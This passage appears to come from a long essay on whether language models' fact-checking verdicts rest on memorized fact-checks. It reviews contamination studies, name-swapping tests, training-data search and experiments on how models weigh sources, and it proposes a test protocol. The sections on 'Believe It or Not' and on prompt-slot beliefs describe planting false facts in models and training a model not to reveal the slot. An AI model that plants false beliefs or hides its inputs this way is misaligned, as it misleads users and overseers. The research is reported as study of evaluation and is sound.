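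In *RealFactBench*, by contrast, all seven models scored lower on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's macro-F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, fell from 70.07 to 48.74 per cent. The model also answered "Unknown" to 29 per cent of the later claims, up from 7.5 per cent, so part of the fall may reflect sensible caution rather than error, depending on how the scoring treats those answers. *RealFactBench* also used the same dates to divide the claims for every model, whatever the model's actual cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newer models in the test, fell only from 73 to 64 per cent, as one would expect if its training text extended to a later date.

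*Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, by contrast, reports higher accuracy on claims from after the cutoff. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66 per cent on earlier claims to 80 per cent on later ones, and GPT-4o's rose too. However, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of all the claims. Its overall accuracy of 73 per cent must cover only the claims it answered, since the two figures add up to more than 100. A model that skips the hard claims can look better on new material than it is. For GPT-3.5, the odds of a correct answer also rose by about 10 per cent with each later year in a claim's date, so its average accuracy would be higher after the cutoff even if the cutoff itself made no difference.

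The older and newer claims in that dataset come from different collections, so they may differ in topic, language and share of false claims as well as in date. New claims can also concern old events, or their wording can reveal whether they are true. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fontana and co-authors in which performance after the cutoff declined only on true claims. A habit of rejecting claims would produce this pattern, because the model would still correctly reject false claims about events missing from its training data.

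Stable performance across the training cutoff isn't strong evidence against memory either. DeVerna and colleagues found that performance changed little by year on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024, but the models did so badly throughout that their scores had little room to fall.

A better design would give the same claims to two models with different training cutoffs. If the newer model's lead is much larger on claims from between the two cutoffs than on older claims, the difficulty of the claims can't explain the difference.

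Even then, the result would show only that the newer model benefits from training on some text about those months. A model whose training ended in 2023 lacks the fact-checks of the Butler shooting, but it also lacks the news reports, the police statements and the encyclopedia article. A person who spent those months at sea without news would also do worse on the same questions, and we wouldn't conclude that their knowledge of earlier politics was just memorized fact-checks.

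### Changing the names

Another approach is to remove the details in a claim that could trigger a memory. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations with blanks in 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC. They then asked Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model, to judge the original and blanked versions without evidence.

| | Original claims | Names removed |
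|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 68% |
| True claims recognised as true | 42% | 13% |
| False claims recognised as false | 85% | 94% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because about 68 per cent of the claims were false and the model now rejected nearly every claim. Accuracy fell only on the true claims. An older control model, whose training ended before the outcomes were known, changed in the opposite direction, which makes memory a more likely explanation for the change in Qwen3-14B.

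But removing names also removes meaning. Qwen3-14B rated the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 as certainly true, and the masked version as certainly false. The masking software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim was that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. That claim is harder to believe even without any memory of Russian vaccines, so the change in rating doesn't show that the first rating rested on a memorized fact-check.

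Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, substituted fictional names instead, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about "VaxGen", and changed the background text to match. Across 17 models, the swap changed accuracy on a standard set of political claims by between −9.8 and +3.1 percentage points. These effects are small. To check whether the test could detect a large one, Xu and Yan trained GPT-4o mini on the test claims and their labels. Swapping the names then lowered its accuracy by 18 points, whereas before this training the swap had raised it by 3. So the ordinary models probably relied much less on memorized labels than the model trained on them did.

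The paper's claim that contamination inflates scores by up to 23 per cent comes from the same experiment. GPT-4o mini's score on claims collected live from social media rose from 0.62 to 0.85 after the researchers trained it on the relevant posts and their labels. The increase shows how much deliberate contamination can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary training does.

Xu and Yan's test on live claims is a stricter version of the cutoff comparison. The models judged each claim, using web pages, several days before fact-checkers supplied the label, so they could not have memorized the verdict. But this kind of test measures performance only on new claims and can't show why a model gets old ones right.

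VaxGen is invented here, so the claim that it suppressed reports of side effects has no right answer, and a sensible model would decline to give one. For the same reason, swapping in invented names is a good way to test whether a model rejects such claims out of habit. Suppose an evaluator replaces Obama with an invented president and the model rejects the story about a Kenyan birth just as firmly. Memory of Obama can't explain that answer, and habit alone could explain its original answer about Obama.

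### Asking the model to write the fact-check

If a model can reproduce what is in a fact-check, it has evidently retained more than a habit. He and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. The model receives a claim and writes a fact-checking article about it from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts statements of evidence from that article and from the one that human fact-checkers published.
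3. An algorithm pairs the two sets of statements one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. It then divides this total by the number of statements in the human article.
4. If the result reaches a threshold, the procedure flags the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

Suppose the human article contains four statements, and the model's article has good matches for three of them, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but none for the fourth. The score is 2.4 / 4, or 0.6.

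He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. One compares words, with a threshold of 25 per cent. The other two compare sentence meanings, which software represents as lists of numbers, with a threshold of 0.6. They chose 0.6 because it best matched the judgments of two people who had assessed 180 of the claims by hand, though agreement was only 76 per cent for one measure and 82 per cent for the other. To reduce errors, they counted a claim as flagged in the main results only if it passed all three thresholds.

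The score doesn't measure whether the model's statements are true. Most such software would rate "Reagan signed the law in 1986" and "Reagan signed the law in 1987" as very similar. Extra statements that match nothing don't lower the score either, so a model can invent a good deal of evidence and still reach the threshold.

The researchers applied the procedure to 491 AVeriTeC claims, the latest from October 2020, and to 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. The new claims scored only a little lower than the old ones. They should have scored far lower if memory of the published fact-checks were the main source of high scores. Across the six models and both measures of meaning, the largest gap was for GPT-5.2, which on one measure averaged 65 per cent on the old claims and 54 per cent on the new ones. Most of the similarity therefore arises even when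 the model is very unlikely to have seen the published fact-check.

The table shows how many of the new claims the procedure flagged, and how accurately each model judged the flagged and unflagged ones.

| Model | Training cutoff | New claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
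| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.31% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | unknown | 29.30% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

The result for GPT-4o mini is the most informative. Its training text ended two years before fact-checkers wrote these articles, yet the procedure flagged more claims for it than for GPT-5.2, whose training text ended just before the articles were written. So a flag can't simply mean that the model has memorized the fact-check. The result for Qwen3.5 is less clear because its cutoff is unknown and its training text may include some of the articles.

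The examples show that a flag can also mean a model knew the facts without having memorized the fact-check. One claim from November 2025 was that Ronald Reagan signed the 1986 law requiring emergency rooms to treat everyone. Another was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. Both fact-checks were new, but they concerned older facts that the models had presumably read about elsewhere.

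The models were 5.0 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate on flagged claims than on unflagged ones. The difference was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All six models could search the web during this part of the study, so the gap doesn't measure unaided memory. He et al. think prior knowledge helps a model go straight to the right evidence. The search records of the two models they examined support this. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, switched to another aspect of the topic 1.2 times per flagged claim and 1.5 times per unflagged one.

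But flagged claims may also be easier, because a fact that many sites have written about is easier both to remember and to find. The researchers checked that the two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, but the groups could still differ in difficulty. Because the procedure flags different claims for different models, one could check whether a model also does better on claims flagged only for *other* models, which its own memory would not explain.

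The procedure has a more serious gap for the question of deference. It detects retained evidence, which a model needs to write a convincing article. A model that had retained only a verdict would write a poor article and would not be flagged, even though this kind of memory most resembles that of a student who has seen the answer key.

Asking a model for details it couldn't work out would come closer to detecting a memorized fact-check. Xu and Yan describe an earlier test in which researchers hid part of a question from a well-known multiple-choice exam and asked GPT-4 to fill the gap. It restored the exact wording 57 per cent of the time, which general knowledge can't explain. An evaluator could do the same with a sentence from PolitiFact's article, or ask which rating PolitiFact gave. A failure would be less informative, because a model can remember the verdict without the wording.

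### Whether models remember exact verdicts

Researchers can use PolitiFact's six-step scale to test whether a model has memorized verdicts. The facts often don't settle whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly False", as the disagreements between PolitiFact and the Washington Post show. If a model still reproduced PolitiFact's middle ratings accurately, the most likely explanation would be that it had memorized them.

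The 15 models that DeVerna and colleagues examined did badly on this test. Relying on what they had learned in training, the standard models scored a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on more than 6,000 claims. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better on average, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38. Most of the models matched fewer verdicts than they would have by answering "False" every time.

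The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, software searched a database of about 24,000 summaries and supplied the three, six or nine closest. These included the right one at least 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, so a model could get the right answer by copying it. The 0.90 therefore shows very little about whether models can reason from evidence to a rating, although DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can match evidence to the correct labels. What the score does establish is that GPT-4o understood the task and could use the six labels correctly once it had the answer. Confusion about the scale can't explain its low unaided score. The explanation must be that for most claims it couldn't retrieve PolitiFact's exact verdict from memory,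 or didn't try to. (This argument doesn't work for the smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 3B, which scored no higher than 0.44 even with the verdict in front of it.)

Web search gave a similar result. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.76 without any summaries, and 46 per cent of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. Looking up the verdict would have been less necessary if the model had memorized it.

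GPT-4's success rate of over 90 per cent on "Pants on Fire" claims also falls when it must give the exact verdict. Quelle and Bovet found that, without web access, it chose "Pants on Fire" for only 29 per cent of them.

Exact verdicts for typical PolitiFact claims therefore seem to be mostly absent from these models' usable memory. This may not extend to the birthplace claim. DeVerna and colleagues asked the models to judge each claim, not to recall PolitiFact's verdict, and a model might have memorized a rating without using it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind today's best. Most importantly, the score averages results over thousands of claims, most of them obscure, so a model could have memorized PolitiFact's rating of the birthplace claim and still score 0.26.

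### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find out what a model was trained on is to search its training data. Only the developer can do this unless the data is public. Researchers therefore usually use *Olmo*, a family of models from the research institute Ai2 with published training data.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds every long stretch of an Olmo model's answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of words in under five seconds on average. If a model's rejection of a claim contained a whole sentence from PolitiFact, the system would find it.

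Exact matching fails, however, when models reword what they have read, as they usually do. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this using code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks up the matching text, leaving short fragments that also appear in many other documents, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. Searches based on shared vocabulary have a similar weakness. In *DebugLM* (2026), a standard search of this type traced 96 per cent of answers to medical questions to the right part of the training data, but only 15 per cent of answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions about popular misconceptions are more relevant to fact-checks. *DebugLM* proposes attaching source tags to documents during training so that the model learns to name the source of its answers, but only a developer can add them.

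Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead, looking through about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in one set of programming problems and for 76 per cent of the problems in another. The filters developers normally use to remove test questions from training data caught at most 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that memory tests based on matching text will probably miss this kind of exposure, and that searching open data is the better method.

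Their tests concern programming and logic puzzles, but the problem seems likely to be worse for fact-checks. Thousands of writers have rebutted the birthplace claim in their own words, so removing every PolitiFact page from the training data would leave nearly all of those rebuttals.

They also trained models on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a test. On one set, scores rose by about 20 points for the other half as well, but scores on related tests generally did not rise. The models had learned how to handle that type of puzzle. If the same thing happens with fact-checks, a model that has read thousands of PolitiFact articles could do better on a claim PolitiFact has never examined, because it is familiar with the kinds of claims PolitiFact tends to rate false. A search for documents about that particular claim would find nothing, so it is harder to call any claim clean.

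Finding a document also doesn't show that the answer came from it. For the birthplace claim, a search would return many articles, and the model could have learned the answer from any of them. *Attribution* methods try to identify which ones it did learn from. They are hard to assess because normally nobody knows which documents those are. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) addressed this by training a model on known documents containing invented facts, then testing whether a method could find those documents.

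*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested methods for tracing a model's answer to its source document, using an invented encyclopedia and nine open models. The test included decoy documents that covered the same topic as the true source but lacked the fact needed for the answer. The best existing search method put the right document in its top ten 37 per cent of the time, and the paper's new method did so 52 per cent of the time. Even with invented facts that had only one origin, plus some paraphrases, the best method missed the source about half the time. A method that can't reliably distinguish a page about Obama's birth from the page from which the model learned where he was born won't settle whether the model is deferring to PolitiFact.

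Showing that an answer rests on a memorized fact-check would require changing the training text and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this on a small scale by adding invented claims to the text and varying their source.

### When remembered facts count as contamination

In November 2025 fact-checkers examined a claim that Barron Trump, the president's youngest son, had announced a 2028 Senate run. The procedure that He and colleagues devised flagged this claim for all six models. The fact-checkers' article and the models' articles all pointed out that senators must be at least 30 and that Barron Trump was born in March 2006. The claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining the age rule from 1787 with his well-known date of birth.

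It is hard to call this cheating, because the model had no verdict to copy and reasoned from the same facts as the professionals. The same goes for the poverty claim. If a fact-checker published an article about it tomorrow, the procedure would probably flag the claim for any model that can do the arithmetic.

He et al. flag such claims because they want to evaluate systems that look for evidence on the web. They call a claim contaminated for a model if the model already has enough of the evidence to skip the search. The flag is correct for that purpose, but it isn't a sign that the model doesn't really know the answer.

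The model knows less here than it seems to. The two facts prove that Barron Trump can't serve in the Senate in 2028, but not that he hasn't announced a run, because someone ineligible for an office can still announce a run for it. If he had announced one in November 2025, GPT-4o mini, with its 2023 cutoff, would have rejected the claim just as confidently. Its belief about his eligibility is well founded, but its belief that he made no announcement isn't sensitive to whether he made one. That belief may still be safe if an announcement was a remote enough possibility.

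Lu and Setiawan instead think a fact-checking system should get credit only for what it could have known at the time of the claim. Their example is the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that made this claim, but in May 2021 it stopped. A model tested on the claim today can draw on everything written since. By this standard, a system can get credit on the Barron Trump claim, since both facts were available long before November 2025, but almost every fact-check of the birthplace claim counts as hindsight.

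They also measured hindsight in the evidence that benchmarks supply. On AVeriTeC, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the model could use pages published after the claim. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight itself and the rest to the model having less to read when later and undated pages were left out. On a second benchmark, where few pages were later than the claim, the difference was negligible.

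A model's reliance on hindsight matters for predicting how it will handle future rumours, but it matters much less to someone who asks a chatbot about Obama's birthplace now and wants an answer that uses everything people have found out since 2008.

Xu and Yan define contamination more broadly than either, to include background material related to the test items. But they consider it a problem only for evaluation. A memory that spoils a test question is legitimate when the model is answering a user. This seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between the two positions on memorized fact-checks.

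These definitions all group fact-checks with other sources of the same information, so none quite suits an evaluator who is judging deference. It is more useful to ask which texts the model could have done without. If a developer deleted every fact-check of the birthplace claim, the model would probably still reject it, because biographies, encyclopedias and ordinary news reports would still give Honolulu as the birthplace. But if only PolitiFact has ever examined a state senator's remark about sewage bonds, deleting that one article might leave the model with only the wording of the remark to judge it by.

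## Testing whether the model gives more weight to reliable sources

People trust experts because the experts have usually been right, and they would trust a gossip less no matter how often the gossip repeated a story. A model's deference to fact-checks is most like this trust if the model learned from them for a similar reason, and least like it if the model would have absorbed a clickbait site's verdict just as readily after the same number of repetitions.

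### Separating reliability from repetition

Real claims are a poor test because careful outlets' verdicts on famous claims are also widely repeated. An experimenter can pull the two apart by adding invented material to a model's training text:

1. Invent two newspapers, the Herald and the Courier, and have each publish reports about invented people. Other documents, such as birth registers, agree with the Herald's reports but often contradict the Courier's.
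2. Have both papers report on new people whom no other document mentions, with the same number of articles in the same style.
3. Ask the model about the new people without naming either paper.
4. Run the experiment again with the papers' names exchanged, and again with extra copies of the Courier's new reports.

Suppose the Herald is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and the Courier only 50 per cent. If the model accepts more of the Herald's new claims when both papers' claims are repeated equally often, it has given weight to reliability. Repeating the Courier's claims more often then tests how much repetition cancels that advantage. For an ideal reader with no other information, one Herald report makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of what it says, while a Courier report leaves them even, even after a hundred copies. A model that accepts the Courier's claim after ten copies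 as readily as the Herald's after one is treating repetition as evidence.

Researchers have run several parts of this design.

### Learning which source to follow

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote "definitions" stating, for example, that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, called tags, which represented sources.

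In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of aliases, together with questions and answers about them. Definitions tagged as reliable always agreed with the answers, and those tagged as unreliable never did. For example, if a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers said that "xyz" was a queen. In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, with equal numbers for each tag. There were no answers to compare these definitions with, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was worth learning.

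When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers fitted the definitions more often if the definitions had the reliable tag. This held across 20 runs with fresh random strings. The difference was small on ordinary questions, such as what "xyz" did for a living, and larger when the researchers simply asked for the person's name. The tags meant nothing before training and the new definitions were equally common, so neither prior reputation nor repetition can explain the preference for the reliable tag.

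The experiments also varied how often each tag was right. A tag that was right half the time made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model learned its occasional false definitions better than the true definitions under the mostly unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in training contradicted those false definitions. People make the same kind of mistake when they defer to a good expert who is wrong on a particular point.

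However, on the test that asked for names, the model did better with definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen before, than with those under the reliable tag. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag and trusted unfamiliar sources by default, much as non-reductionists think hearers should. But that wouldn't explain why it did worse with a tag that had a perfect record than with a new one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

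The effect also seems to come more from how training works than from any judgment about sources. It appeared in an image classifier, and it disappeared in the language model when the definition put the person's name before the alias. The researchers' main hypothesis is that the first stage of training leaves the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also shifts its answers to related questions. As support, they found that when a definition had the reliable tag, the changes that training on it would make to the model's parameters were more similar in direction to the changes from training on the matching answers.

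They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell from a question about an alias which tag its definition had carried, but in the standard set-up it couldn't. So the source had affected how well the model learned the claim, but the model probably wasn't retrieving the source when it answered. If fact-checks work the same way, a model could learn more from PolitiFact because of its record and still have no way to reconsider a verdict after PolitiFact lost its credibility.

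In *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a source counts as "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training text, whether or not that text is true. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies of invented people, attributed to two sets of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies without a named source supported one set of newspapers or the other. For the rest, each side had exactly one text. When the extra biographies were evenly split, the model showed no preference on the people with one text from each side. When most of the extra biographies supported one side, the model favoured that side's claims about these people too.

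This is close to the Herald and Courier experiment, and it shows that the model weights claims by source even when the tested claims are repeated equally often. But the model came to favour certain newspapers because they agreed with the majority of the other texts. A model trained mostly on rumour sites could learn to discount PolitiFact in the same way. Li and colleagues even reversed a preference from the model's original training. The model initially chose claims in newspaper style over claims in the style of a novel about 64 per cent of the time, but it came to favour the novels' claims after further training in which nine out of ten supporting texts backed them.

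To test whether a model can learn to follow a careful but unpopular source, an experimenter would need a standard of correctness other than majority opinion, such as arithmetic. The Herald could publish correct sums like those behind the poverty claim, while most other sites got them wrong. If the model then favoured the Herald on new claims it could not check, it would have learned from the Herald's accuracy rather than its popularity.

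### When credibility made little difference

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested apparent credibility on a much larger scale and found that it hardly mattered. They planted false facts in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web pages. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

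They measured depth of belief in three ways:

- *Generality*: whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: whether the model keeps to the fact after longer reasoning, a warning that its training included something false, or a debate with another model.
- *Internal representation*: whether a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classifies the planted fact as true.

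The planted facts often did well on all three, except for those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. So a model's firm defence of a claim is not evidence that it learned the claim from a good source. A model that keeps rejecting the birthplace claim when challenged might have learned to do so from any large, consistent body of text.

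To test credibility, the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model's belief in the planted story was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though that edit also made the documents more generic. In a separate comparison that started with poor-quality documents, making them consistent with the planted story and stating it more directly raised belief much more than making the documents realistic.

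The researchers began every document with a line saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This warning weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and answered no. In Lackey's terms, the training text contained a defeater that the model could recognise when asked but that did not stop it from learning the claim.

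These documents argued for the claim after a one-line warning, whereas a fact-check argues against it throughout, so this result doesn't mean that fact-checks teach models the falsehoods they rebut. The documents are more like a withdrawn fact-check that stays online with a short editor's note above the original text. A model trained on that page may well learn the original verdict.

The two credibility results can both be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their tags a track record within the training text, and the model had little other evidence to use. Slocum and colleagues changed the names inside tens of thousands of documents that all agreed, with no rival source. If source reliability has a modest effect, it could be detectable when evidence is scarce but not when 40,000 documents agree. In the latter experiments, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so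 repeating the credibility test in that range would be informative. If this explanation is right, PolitiFact's reputation would matter more for an obscure claim that only PolitiFact has checked than for the birthplace claim, which thousands of writers have rebutted.

### Beliefs set through the prompt

A newer method avoids training a separate model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts. They placed each document after a prompt that stated its fact in a marked slot. They then put facts the model had never seen into the slot and checked whether it acted on them.

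The main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the slot or the prompt. On simple questions it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. A single statement in the slot could therefore have much of the effect of thousands of documents, because training had taught the model that the slot's contents matched the text that followed. The beliefs were shallower than those produced by training on a single fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back.

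The researchers also read the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity partway through the model's processing into the words it points towards. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens output. When the slot held a false fact, these words were common in the original model, but about as rare in the trained model as they were for true facts. The researchers later rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot, and they point out that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. The lens provides a separate check, though a lack of words like "false" is weaker evidence than a positive sign of belief.

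These measures can mislead someone judging deference. The belief rate counts a model as not believing a fact if its answer attributes the fact to a source, but a good hearer can believe PolitiFact and still cite it. The push-back test gives credit for holding firm after the user says that authoritative sources disagree, so Quinn, who would believe his friend Kevin against any evidence, would get full marks. Depth of belief shows that the model has something like a belief, but a separate test is needed to show whether that belief responds to the right reasons.

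### Choosing between sources in a prompt

The slot experiment has only one source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations.

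Repetition overturned this ranking. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies named different users, but only about 6 points when a single copy named both users at the top, and in that case the models still favoured the agency's version. An ideal reader would give some weight to a second witness but none to a second copy, which is nearly the opposite of what the models did. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

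Those models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are well behind the current best. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) also tested newer models in *What Counts as Evidence?*. Their prompts described two sources that disagreed and gave how often each had been right before. The researchers swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and measured how far the model's choices moved. They separately asked the model which source had the better record. They also measured how far its choices moved when reports rested on independent evidence rather than on a single original report.

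| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but GPT-6 Sol always followed that source and Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records. GPT-5.4 gave much more weight to whether the evidence was independent, which is also reasonable. These cases have no correct answer, so the results measure what influences a model's answers, not its accuracy. They show that a model can identify the more reliable source without giving it more weight, so the two have to be tested separately. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing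 evidence to the prompt, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose by 39 points in one Qwen model and 47 in another. If an evaluation's prompt tells the model to pay attention to sources, the result may therefore reflect that instruction rather than the model's usual behavior.

Models do less well with real outlets, whose reputations they have to remember. The 2026 benchmark *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* compared outside ratings of news sites with how far models changed their answers when those sites were cited, and found a correlation of only 0.089. The models' own ratings of the sites correlated moderately with the outside ratings (0.41), and their answer changes correlated more strongly with their own ratings (0.46) than with the outside ones. So the models partly misjudged the sites and partly failed to act on their own judgments. Bigger and newer models were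 better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources.

A single rating per outlet is also crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that a source's credibility can depend on the claim, so it gives invented informants identical records and compares natural with spiritual explanations of the same event. Similarly, fact-checkers' verdicts on birth records deserve more weight than their verdicts on what caused inflation.

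All these experiments test how the model treats sources in its prompt. They don't show how it weighed sources during training, when it learned about the birthplace claim. A model could be very good at identifying the more reliable of two articles in a prompt and still have memorized its political facts from whichever articles were most common in its training data.

### Agreement with trusted publishers, and loaded wording

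*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Google researchers, proposed a more direct score. It defined trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a matter is uncertain or controversial, and measured it with questions drawn from fact-checking articles. Balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 80 per cent as the researchers tested larger versions of PaLM 2. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on true and false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get only 50 per cent.

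That rules out pure habit as an explanation of the best score, but it doesn't show that the models gave trusted publishers more weight. Larger models also memorize more of their training data, and fact-checkers' verdicts on well-known claims are usually the majority view. A model that followed the majority would agree with trusted sources wherever they hold the majority view.

Models may also respond to the writing style of a reliable source. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of a set of German claims with a politically loaded alternative, such as "mandatory contributions" in place of "social contributions". They kept 930 pairs that two annotators agreed stated the same facts, and asked six models whether each version was true.

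Judgmental words, such as "dirt slingers" for coal power plants, made all six models more likely to answer "false". Asking for an objective judgment didn't remove this effect. The political leaning of the wording had a significant effect on only three models, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Annotators often disagreed about which way a word leaned, so the study could have missed a modest political bias.

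Jakob and colleagues suggest that emotionally loaded language may be rarer in factually reliable texts. If so, a model that rates emotionally worded claims lower is using a cue that works fairly well on average, much like the preference for newspaper style. The cue still fails when a true sentence is angry or a fabricated story reads like a news report. They also note that the original claims might have been in the training data. A model could then rate the altered versions lower because their wording is less familiar, even if tone itself had no effect.

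### A test protocol

The Herald and Courier experiment is the most direct test for anyone who can train a model. An evaluator who can only question the model can use four kinds of test item. Each item should include a count of how much text supports the claim and how much opposes it, and the evaluator should ask about the claim several times in neutral words.

*Reworded claims* should come in two versions, one with a different tone but the same facts, and one that keeps most of the words but changes whether the claim is true. For example, "Barack Obama's father was born in Kenya" is true but closely resembles the false claim that Obama himself was born there. A model that has only linked "Obama", "Kenya" and "false" will get the sentence about his father wrong. Similarly, the poverty claim becomes true if Florida is left out, because about 38 million people were below the poverty line and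 Texas had about 29 million residents.

True claims that sound like conspiracy theories can show whether a model rejects claims just because of how they sound. The Tuskegee study is a good start, but it has been written about so often that a model could get it right through repetition alone. Lesser-known cases from court records or official inquiries are better. The most useful claims are those that careful sources confirm but a larger number of popular sites deny, because a model that gives more weight to reliable sources would answer differently from one that follows repetition.

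Withdrawn verdicts test whether the model responds to evidence that undermines a fact-check. The evaluator should choose claims that rest on a single fact-check, because losing one article shouldn't affect a belief with many other sources, such as where Obama was born. In one conversation, the evaluator shows the model a notice that the checker withdrew the verdict because the reporter had invented an interview. In a second, the notice only corrects a spelling mistake, and in a third, the user only sounds doubtful. The evaluator should also ask about verdicts that were withdrawn well before the training cutoff, without mentioning the withdrawal, to see whether the model learned the correction.

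An evaluator can test the model on claims where trusted sources disagree, so that it can't simply agree with the experts. Some real examples exist, such as the claim about DMX's vaccination, which Snopes and PolitiFact rated differently. The evaluator can also write pairs of conflicting reports and swap the sources' track records, which should change the model's answer, then add copies of one report, which shouldn't.

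| Test item | Result that favours counting the answers as knowledge | Result that favours treating them as a product of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded claims | The verdict changes with the facts and not with the tone | The verdict follows familiar or loaded words |
| True claims that sound like conspiracy theories | The model accepts them, even when popular sites deny them | The model rejects them, or accepts only the famous ones |
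| Withdrawn verdicts | Confidence falls after a real withdrawal but not after a spelling correction or vague doubt | The old verdict survives, or any doubt overturns it |
| Conflicting trusted sources | The better record or better evidence decides, or the model reports the conflict | The more frequently repeated verdict wins |

A model might well pass the test when the source is in the prompt and fail when it has to rely on training. That result would support letting it judge articles that a user or search engine supplies, but would count against treating its memorized verdicts as informed reliance on experts. Someone who thinks a hearer needs only a reliable source to gain knowledge could still call those verdicts knowledge if the developers had selected the training text carefully enough. The developers would then deserve the credit for choosing good sources, and an evaluator would have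 to examine how they chose them.

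## Deciding whether to keep, separate or remove heavily fact-checked claims

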